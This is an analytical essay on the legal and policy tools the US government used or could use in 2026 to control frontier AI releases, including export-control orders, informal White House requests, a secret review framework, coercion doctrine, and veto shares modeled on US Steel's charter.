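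Even if the model is technology, a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives it, because the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access is not a release either. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when the user gets no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House apparently read the law the same way, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter.

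The department could answer that a model differs from ordinary software because a customer can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backward from object code to the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is good, but it helps only with users inside the United States, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports.

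Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He separates three things it might control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but controlling them would restrict only the few people who handle them, such as Anthropic's foreign researchers. Some outputs might also qualify, because code for a cyberattack could be information required to use a controlled item. To justify a ban on all foreign access on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs, which was in dispute.

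The license requirement's worldwide scope is also hard to justify under Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. To require a license for an accountant in Canada, for example, the department would probably have to argue that anyone abroad might pass the model on. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section this way.

Anthropic had one other possible defense, an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. That defense would have been hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that its customers never receive the model.

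The department had a reasonable claim to authority over the weights and perhaps over some outputs. Its claim to authority over every foreigner's use of the model was weak. A court that read the regulations as the Supreme Court had just read IEEPA would probably have rejected that claim, unless the court deferred to the executive on the security risk.

### Challenges in court and in Congress

No court had to decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic objected in public but complied, and chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Legion argued in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also raised IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, but that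 argument would have been hard to win because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms.

An order that lasts 18 days is hard to challenge in court. A judge might have ruled on an emergency motion in that time, but a full ruling on whether access counts as an export would have taken months, as the supply-chain cases did. Once the department withdrew the order, there was little left to sue over, and the department kept its interpretation of the law.

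On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it, and whether other developers would receive similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave only a partial answer at a budget hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An interim control would lose much of its value if it had to wait for a long review. But without interagency review, a single department can withdraw a product from the market on evidence that no other agency has to examine.

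Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay, with outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favoritism, two safeguards that the June order lacked.

### From export control to release veto

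Lutnick's letter did not prohibit American citizens in the United States from using Fable. They lost access because Anthropic serves the model over the internet without knowing its users' nationalities. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, such as a French student in Boston, and blocking foreign connections would not have identified them.

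Screening out foreign users would have needed to be almost perfect. Suppose a service has 10 million foreign users and a filter that excludes 99.9% of them. It would still serve 10,000 people without a license, and prosecutors could argue that each was a separate violation. A criminal conviction would require proof of willfulness, but a company that knew its filter missed some users could not be confident that prosecutors would fail to prove it. With the order already in effect, shutting down was the only safe choice.

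An export control therefore works as a domestic release veto only while the developer cannot separate its foreign users from the rest. A company that sold only to vetted American businesses would have less trouble, but it would still have to deal with its customers' foreign staff, which is presumably why Lutnick exempted them on June 26. A developer could also check passports before opening accounts. It would lose some customers and have to store sensitive documents, but a later order would then cut off only its foreign users. The regulations exempt published software, so a developer that had already published its weights for anyone to download might escape the control altogether, which makes the law hardest on the developers that keep the most control over their models.

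The power is weaker against training, because a developer can train a model in the United States and use it internally without exporting anything, as long as no foreign national gets the technology. But many of the people who build these models are foreign nationals, so a license requirement on the weights could slow training by removing part of the team. Rozenshtein warns that it could also exclude researchers the company needs to fix the weakness that worries officials.

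The June order came three days after the public release, too late to prevent any misuse of the model in that time. BIS could send a similar letter before a launch. Because these letters are confidential, outsiders might then see only a postponed release date. The June letter became public mainly because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two products were no longer available, and because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

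The department has kept the right to reimpose the controls, and any developer that serves the public online can now estimate how much such a letter would harm its business. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request, without a public order.

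## Requests backed by unused powers

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after two White House offices asked it to, although no official had ordered it. The request came two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Developers received several more requests that summer, none backed by a public order. The force of such a request depends largely on what the company thinks would happen if it refused.

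### Why a company might comply without an order

A company that receives a request can compare the cost of complying with the expected cost of refusing. Let C be the net cost of doing what officials ask, p the company's estimate of the chance that they will compel it if it refuses, and L its loss if they do. The company complies when

C < p × L

The figures in this example are invented. Officials ask a developer to limit a new model to a few customers for two weeks, which would cost it $60 million in sales. An order taking the model offline would cost it $400 million, counting lost sales, customers who leave for rivals, and legal fees. If the developer puts the chance of an order at 10%, refusing has an expected cost of $40 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so it refuses. It complies if it puts the chance at 25%, which raises the expected cost of refusing to $100 million.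 The break-even chance is 60/400, or 15%.

Officials do not need a strong legal case for this to work. Even a developer sure of winning in court would lose sales until a judge ruled. An order against one company also gives every other company a reason to raise its estimate of p.

C is a net figure because the company may want some of what officials ask for. If the developer in the example thought two more weeks of safety testing were worth $50 million, its net cost would be only $10 million, and it would comply at any chance above 2.5%. If it valued the testing at more than $60 million, it would comply without any threat. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a company was afraid.

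The inequality also fits Baker's point about unused authority, since p × L can be large even if officials never invoke the law. Baker thought officials could raise p by talking about using it. Biden had promised as a candidate to make full use of the Defense Production Act, and Baker concluded that public expectations and a willingness to use the law "can be as important as the authority itself".

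### The voluntary review order

Some developers were showing their models to the government well before the confrontations of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI reached testing agreements with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The White House then drafted an executive order on reviewing models before release. It invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the president reportedly worried that the order would hold American developers back in competition with Chinese ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*,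 attributed the postponement to a few last-minute calls and noted that the draft had already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft order would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The figure was 30 days in the version Trump signed on June 2, so developers, or people sympathetic to them, clearly had some bargaining power.

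The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to those models. The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to its other "trusted partners", so the public might wait much longer. Developers would also "collaborate" with the government to choose those partners.

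Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, took this as a sign that the administration prefers cooperation to regulation. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Defense Production Act and export controls. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing system could not sue under section 3(c).

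Arnold & Porter noted that the order mentions no consequence for a developer that does not participate, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export order under a different law.

### The GPT-5.6 request

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Both offices advise the president and do not license products. As far as is publicly known, they cited no statute and made no explicit threat.

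On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with a more powerful official, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on June 26. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it was doing this at the government's request. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because limiting access keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. But it called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

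OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The company later said that it sent names and officials gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The difference between approval and feedback may not matter much in practice, because a company that needs officials' goodwill for a wide launch is unlikely to admit a customer they have objected to.

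The request leaked when The Information reported what Altman had told employees, and OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the preview began.

### Who chooses the customers

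Before the summer, developers chose who got early access to their most powerful models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar cybersecurity program. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organizations could have the latest models. One source expected future rollouts to require explicit government approval of each partner, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

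That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities together. One source said it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The June order does not give the White House that power. It describes a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning and patches, and the order's clause on trusted partners provides for collaboration but not a government veto.

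A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official called all testing and meetings voluntary and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial may be legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait for the green light it received on July 7. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, unless "approving access" meant something weaker than it sounds. The account of Gold Eagle rests on anonymous sources, and neither company confirmed it in CNBC's article, so it is unclear how much control over its partner list either had handed over.

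### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House said on Monday, August 3, that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

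Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it, and the June order did not require them to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the meeting, so they were working largely from memory, Axios reported in September. Even those who attended still had several questions, including how to approach the government, who reviews the models and which models are covered. One source said the definition more or less relied on companies recognizing a new frontier model when they were making one.

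Some companies had not seen the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A developer that has seen the rules can estimate what compliance will cost and what will annoy officials, while a start-up that hasn't might do more than officials asked or offend them without knowing.

The framework was also due to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The government has less leverage over such models because it cannot recall weights that anyone can download, but politics may explain the exemption just as well. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models, took part in the August meetings.

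The government also limited other public information about its reviews. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that had tested Anthropic's safeguards, to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources for this.

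In early September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework, amid allegations that the administration could be using it to hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House had still not published the text on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

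### British testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests leading developers' models before release, with the developers taking part voluntarily. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

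The official cited no law, but the Commerce Department could have tried to require an export license before a foreign agency received a model. This request was therefore closer to an existing power than the request about GPT-5.6.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and it announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model while it worked with the government to widen access. OpenAI's response is not public.

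Politico reported the White House's request on September 24, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Without those sources, outsiders would have seen only that the institute had not tested Mythos 5.1, plus a hint of the reason in Anthropic's wording.

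### The case for asking informally

A request can take effect faster than a formal rule. OpenAI's preview started two days after Altman spoke to Lutnick, whereas the Commerce Department spent a year on its reporting rule for AI developers and never finished it.

A request is also easy to adjust. OpenAI expected to add customers within a week of starting the preview, and the restriction ended without a hearing or a new rule. The restriction was also milder than the export order, which had cut off customers already using Fable. Some partners had access to GPT-5.6 from the start, and everyone else could keep using OpenAI's older models.

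Secrecy is useful when the concern is hacking. If a test shows that a new model can break into a widely used banking system, publishing the result before the banks have installed a patch would tell attackers where to look. This is a good reason to classify test results, and perhaps the tests themselves. It is a much weaker reason to hide how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners or how a company can object to a decision, because the White House could publish those rules without revealing any vulnerabilities.

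Critics mostly object to the lack of rules, and many accept that the government should act. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favors AI safety, told CNN that the government may properly recall dangerous models, but that its approach was ad hoc, opaque and "possibly lawless". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". CNN reported that companies were confused about who was in charge, since the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI from the White House.

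Speed also benefits the government more than the company, because the company has no deadline to hold officials to. Altman hoped for a general release of GPT-5.6 after a couple of weeks and got it, but he had no legal right to it. Delay was also becoming more harmful. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had defended the government's case against Anthropic in June, warned that the United States would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

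### When a request becomes coercion

The Constitution limits what officials can achieve by asking. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing publications it found objectionable. The commission could not ban anything, but it had a duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The notices frightened distributors into withdrawing the books. Four publishers sued, and the state conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

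Rhode Island argued that the commission had only given advice. The state's supreme court had pointed out that one distributor was "free" to ignore the notices, according to the excerpt in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*. The US Supreme Court instead looked "through forms to the substance" and held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional.

The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's top financial regulator, had allegedly pressed companies she regulated to stop doing business with the NRA, a gun rights group. A district court thought her actions could amount to a "veiled threat", but an appeals court found only permissible government speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that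 officials may not use threats against third parties to punish or suppress speech they dislike. Because it was ruling on the complaint alone, it decided only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it occurred.

Courts have to distinguish attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). Many lower courts look at four factors: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

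On those factors, the GPT-5.6 request is a close case. The two offices that made it had no regulatory authority over OpenAI, but Lutnick did. Nobody is known to have mentioned consequences, but OpenAI could infer them from the order to Anthropic. OpenAI's public statements would weaken its case most in court, because the company presented its decision as cooperation and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation.

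A developer would have more trouble showing that the government was suppressing speech. The Rhode Island commission disliked certain books, and Vullo allegedly disliked the NRA's advocacy. The officials who contacted OpenAI worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems, and there is no sign that they objected to any opinion. A developer might argue that releasing a model is itself expression, but courts have not settled that. The two precedents would help a developer more if officials pressed it to change its model's political answers, or asked customers to drop the developer because its chief executive had criticized the president.

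Ordinary administrative law doesn't offer much help either. Companies can usually challenge an agency's final action, but a nonbinding request probably doesn't count as one. A restriction that lasts 13 days, as the export order did, is also too short for most lawsuits.

To get a court to review the government's position, a developer would probably have to refuse the request and wait for an order. It would then have something to challenge, but it would already be bearing the loss L that it could have avoided by complying. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the publishers and the NRA sued, not the distributors and insurers that officials had pressured.

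### Fear, shared concern and commercial interest

The best evidence that OpenAI feared compulsion is its own explanation that compliance was the "strongest path to broader availability." OpenAI presumably expected refusal to make broad availability slower or less certain, which is close to what the inequality expresses. It had also just seen the export order follow Anthropic's reported refusal of an informal request. Anthropic never confirmed that account, but OpenAI would have had to take it seriously.

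Other evidence suggests that the companies shared the government's concern. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the export order. Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to selected partners in April without being ordered to. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached the most dangerous level on its own hacking scale, but it also wrote that tests could not capture every way of misusing the model, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It planned two more weeks of human testing during the preview, so it may already have been prepared to accept a short delay.

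OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. It wanted a predictable process for later models and was helping to design one. A reputation for cooperation helps a company that sells to the government, particularly when its main rival has been fighting the Pentagon in court. The preview also let some large customers start using the model immediately.

Still, shared concern cannot explain the whole restriction. OpenAI said it was limiting access because the government had asked, and it objected to the practice in the same announcement. It might have phased the release anyway, but it would hardly have asked officials to comment on its customer list. A mix of fear and commercial calculation must explain the rest, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

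The request about British testers makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. Leading developers had been giving the institute early access by choice, so they evidently saw some value in it. Withholding a model brings in no sales and removes skilled testers, so a developer's own safety concerns don't easily explain it. The remaining explanation is a wish to please the government or avoid its displeasure. Anthropic had a specific reason to avoid displeasing it, because Lutnick could reimpose the June controls if the company stopped cooperating. But the request was also easy to satisfy, and when C is close to zero, even a company that thinks compulsion very unlikely will comply.

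## What a veto share would add to existing powers

OpenAI could have refused to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and officials would have needed a law to stop the launch. If the government had held a veto share in OpenAI that covered model releases, the company would have needed the government's written consent to launch. As far as is publicly known, no leading AI developer has issued a veto share to the government. US Steel has, and its charter is the best available guide to what an AI developer's share might contain.

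### How US Steel's veto share works

A veto share starts with a change to the company's charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the board normally proposes the amendment and the shareholders vote on it. The amendment creates a class of stock with a single share, lists the decisions that require consent and names who must give it. It can also set whether the holder may transfer the share and when the share's powers end.

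The government's veto share in US Steel came out of a CFIUS review. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the committee has 45 days to review a foreign takeover and 45 more to investigate it. It can attach conditions to the deal or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Japan's Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. The committee found a threat to national security but could not agree on a remedy, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April. In June the companies won approval by signing a national security agreement that included the veto share, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026).

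According to the law firm Cravath, the government holds one share of Class G stock (G for gold), which it cannot sell or transfer and which carries no economic benefit. The share also lets the government appoint one director.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the veto clause from US Steel's June 2025 charter. The clause lists ten decisions that require consent. They include moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, moving the company's legal home abroad, delaying or reducing promised investments, closing plants, and making a material acquisition of an American competitor. Others are closer to daily management, such as letting the company's average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index, cutting base salaries, or making material changes in where it gets its raw materials.

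The first action that requires the government's consent is any change to the charter, so the shareholders cannot vote the veto away. Any action that requires consent is void from the start if taken without it. Some of the share's vetoes expire, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share perpetual. The veto on closing the Granite City plant in Illinois ends in June 2027, the one on salaries in 2030 and the one on closing other plants in 2035.

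The clause requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the power belonged "to whoever the president is", which contradicts the clause. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* concluded that this was a personal veto and not a true golden share. By November the company had restated its charter again, and in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) described himself as the holder of the Class G share, gave the consent power to an under secretary of commerce and put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board.

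The share had its first test in September 2025, when US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people stood to lose their jobs. The company soon reversed its decision. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the president had used the share to stop the shutdown, and the Harvard comment also treats the episode as a veto. But the White House told reporters that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (TTNews). On that account, nobody formally refused consent, and the threat was enough. US Steel gave way even though it might have argued that the halt was a "Temporary Idling", which the clause exempts.

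Trump said the share gave him "total control" over the relevant decisions, according to Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. That overstates a power to refuse, but a veto can come close to a power to command if the actions that need consent include a failure to act. US Steel may not, without consent, "fail to follow the recommendation" of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade cases, so in practice it must do what they recommend. A similar line in an AI developer's charter, forbidding it to depart from the government's advice on safeguards, would give officials something like a regulator's power over that company.

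### Where the share would sit in Anthropic's charter

A veto share might have to coexist with a developer's other special shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock market listing, describes two. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the other would go to a company owned by the seven co-founders.

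| | Anthropic Class T | Anthropic Class F | US Steel Class G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The co-founders' company | The president |
| Power | Elects and removes most of the board | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | Consent to ten listed matters, and one director |
| Economic rights | None | None | None |
| When it ends | No expiry date | When fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days | No expiry date for the share, but some vetoes lapse |

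Lichtenberg (2026) reports the expiry terms for Anthropic's shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Investors in the public Class A stock will together never have more than 49.9% of the general vote.

To add a veto share after the listing, the government would need the cooperation of the board and the founders. The board, most of which is chosen by the trust, would normally have to propose the amendment. The founders could then approve it with their own 50.1%, whatever the public shareholders thought. If the trust resisted, officials might still be able to get around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

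Unlike the other two shares, the government's could be used to veto a single product launch or training run directly. The trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it influences a launch only through the directors it picks. The founders' share decides shareholder votes, and shareholders do not vote on launches. A government veto could also conflict with the trust's main power. If the charter made dismissing the chief executive a reserved matter, for example, the government could keep in office someone the trust's directors wanted to remove.

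### Government aims and the powers that serve them

In this comparison, a power is strong if it has a clear legal basis and works against an ordinary American developer. It is contested if a court might reject it or it works only in some circumstances.

| Aim | DPA | IEEPA and export controls | Purchasing and exclusion | CFIUS | Veto share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Strong: section 705 compels answers | Contested: covers only foreign dealings and exports | Contested: a supplier can decline the contract | Contested: needs a foreign party to a deal | Contested: reveals only what a consent request contains |
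| Compel a sale to the state | Strong for an existing product, contested for new terms or retraining | Absent: these laws restrict dealings | Absent: a supplier can refuse and lose the business | Contested: only as a condition of a foreign deal | Contested: only if the charter forbids the company to refuse |
| Block a release | Contested: a power to "allocate" may not include a ban | Contested: worked in June 2026 on a doubtful reading of the law | Absent: the developer can sell to others | Contested: only as a condition of a foreign deal | Strong if listed: no launch without consent |
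| Stop a training run | Contested: can divert chips but probably not ban the run | Contested: affects foreign staff more than the run itself | Absent: the developer can train for other customers | Contested: only as a condition of a foreign deal | Strong if listed: no run without consent |
| Block a sale or relocation of the company | Absent: Title I covers supply, not ownership | Contested: needs a foreign interest or a controlled export | Absent: officials can only threaten to buy elsewhere | Strong for a foreign buyer, absent for an American one | Strong if listed: no merger or move without consent |
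| Change its leadership | Absent: Title I excludes employment contracts | Absent: no power over appointments | Absent: officials can only make a change the price of a contract | Contested: only as a condition of a foreign deal | Contested: can block a candidate but not install one |

Every "strong" rating in the last column depends on written terms that the company has accepted, and the government would have to negotiate such terms with each developer.

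CFIUS conditions can be broad. US Steel's agreement requires American citizens in key management posts, and committee agreements with other companies have let the government appoint certain officers. But the committee can set conditions only when a foreign investor is involved, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can usually drop the deal.

### Blocking a release

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in ten days, and government testers find that the model can break into widely used banking software. Officials can ask for a delay. If the developer refuses, the Commerce Department can send it an export-control letter that takes effect the same day.

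The letter would stop the whole launch only if the developer, like Anthropic in June, could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that checked passports could still launch to Americans on schedule.

With a veto share, the developer would have to get the government's consent before the launch. Officials could refuse or ask for stronger safeguards without having to find that foreign military intelligence might obtain the model. Checking passports would not help the developer, because the veto would cover a release to anyone. If the developer went to court, it would mostly have to argue that its plan was not a "release" under the charter's definition.

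That definition would be hard to write. It could include a preview for 20 customers, use by the developer's own engineers, or a small update to a model already on sale. A clause covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic says used less. If the clause covered every version, officials would spend much of their time approving routine changes while the developer waited for each decision.

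A veto would also have done little about the weakness that prompted the Fable order. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards after the model's general release, to which the government would presumably already have consented. To cover weaknesses found after release, the charter would have to let the holder withdraw consent or make keeping a model on the market a reserved matter.

A veto share would also be hard to enforce against a model launch. US Steel's charter makes an act void if it lacks the required consent. That works for a merger, because a court can treat it as if it never happened. A court cannot do that for a model that a million people have already used, much less for weights that strangers have downloaded, so the government would need an injunction before the launch or very soon after it.

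A veto share would also carry weaker penalties than export controls. An executive who willfully violated an export order could go to prison for up to 20 years, whereas a breach of a company's charter is normally a civil matter. The Harvard comment argues that the government can enforce the US Steel terms under section 721, but it also cites Bauerle Danzman's view that the enforcement options are relatively weak. A veto share in an AI developer would lack even that statutory support unless it came out of a CFIUS deal. Even with a veto share, officials might therefore send a defiant developer an export letter, because violating it could bring criminal penalties.

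### Blocking a sale to an American buyer

Suppose a large American cloud company offers to buy a frontier developer, and officials worry that one firm would own both the developer's model and much of the computing power that rival developers rent.

CFIUS would have no authority over a deal in which all the money and directors were American. Section 721, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, covers mergers and takeovers "by or with any foreign person" that could lead to foreign control of an American business. It also covers some smaller foreign investments in companies that develop critical technologies, if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. Critical technologies include those controlled under section 4817, which Lutnick cited for his order on Fable and Mythos. So the committee might be able to review the purchase if a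 foreign fund joined the bid and got a seat on the developer's board.

IEEPA and export controls would not apply either without a foreign interest or an export, and Title I does not cover ownership. Antitrust law does apply, and large buyers usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days before closing. But to block the merger, the government would have to persuade a court that the merger might substantially reduce competition. Fear that the new owner would weaken the model's safeguards or refuse to work with the army would not be enough.

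A carefully drafted veto share could fill this gap. Officials could refuse consent to the merger without having to prove that it would harm competition or security. Their threat to treat the deal as void would be credible, because no buyer would pay billions of dollars for a company it might not legally own.

Copying US Steel's list, however, would not give the government a veto over a later sale of the developer, because none of the list's ten matters is a sale of US Steel itself. Adding a veto on mergers alone would not be enough, because a buyer can also get control by purchasing shares directly from their owners, without any action by the company. The drafters would also need to restrict share transfers. Under Delaware law, a new restriction of that kind generally does not bind existing shares unless their holders vote for it or agree to it.

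At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. To win a vote, the buyer would need either the founders' support or a deadlock among them, because if most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A stock. In a deadlock, a merger backed by 60% of the Class A votes would get 60% of the total, but the trust's directors could still decline to propose it.

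While the founders' share exists, a government veto would therefore be an extra barrier to a takeover that is already difficult. It would matter more after the founders left and their share lapsed. At a developer with one vote per share and no trust, it might be the government's only dependable way to stop an American buyer on security grounds.

### Equity stakes without a veto

The 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI companies were mostly about money. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a wider plan in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports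 that the talks were at an early stage and that Sam Altman had argued that a public stake was the best way to share the gains from AI. A month earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

Neither idea requires a veto, and even a large stake can come with little control. Anthropic's Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so 5% of them would give the government about 2.5% of that vote, and half of them would give it about 25%. The founders could outvote it in either case, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Anthropic also has a class of non-voting stock, which would give the government a financial interest and almost no votes.

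A government that owned part of one developer would profit when that company did well, which might make it slower to restrict the company's products or quicker to restrict a competitor's. A veto share with no economic rights would avoid this conflict of interest.

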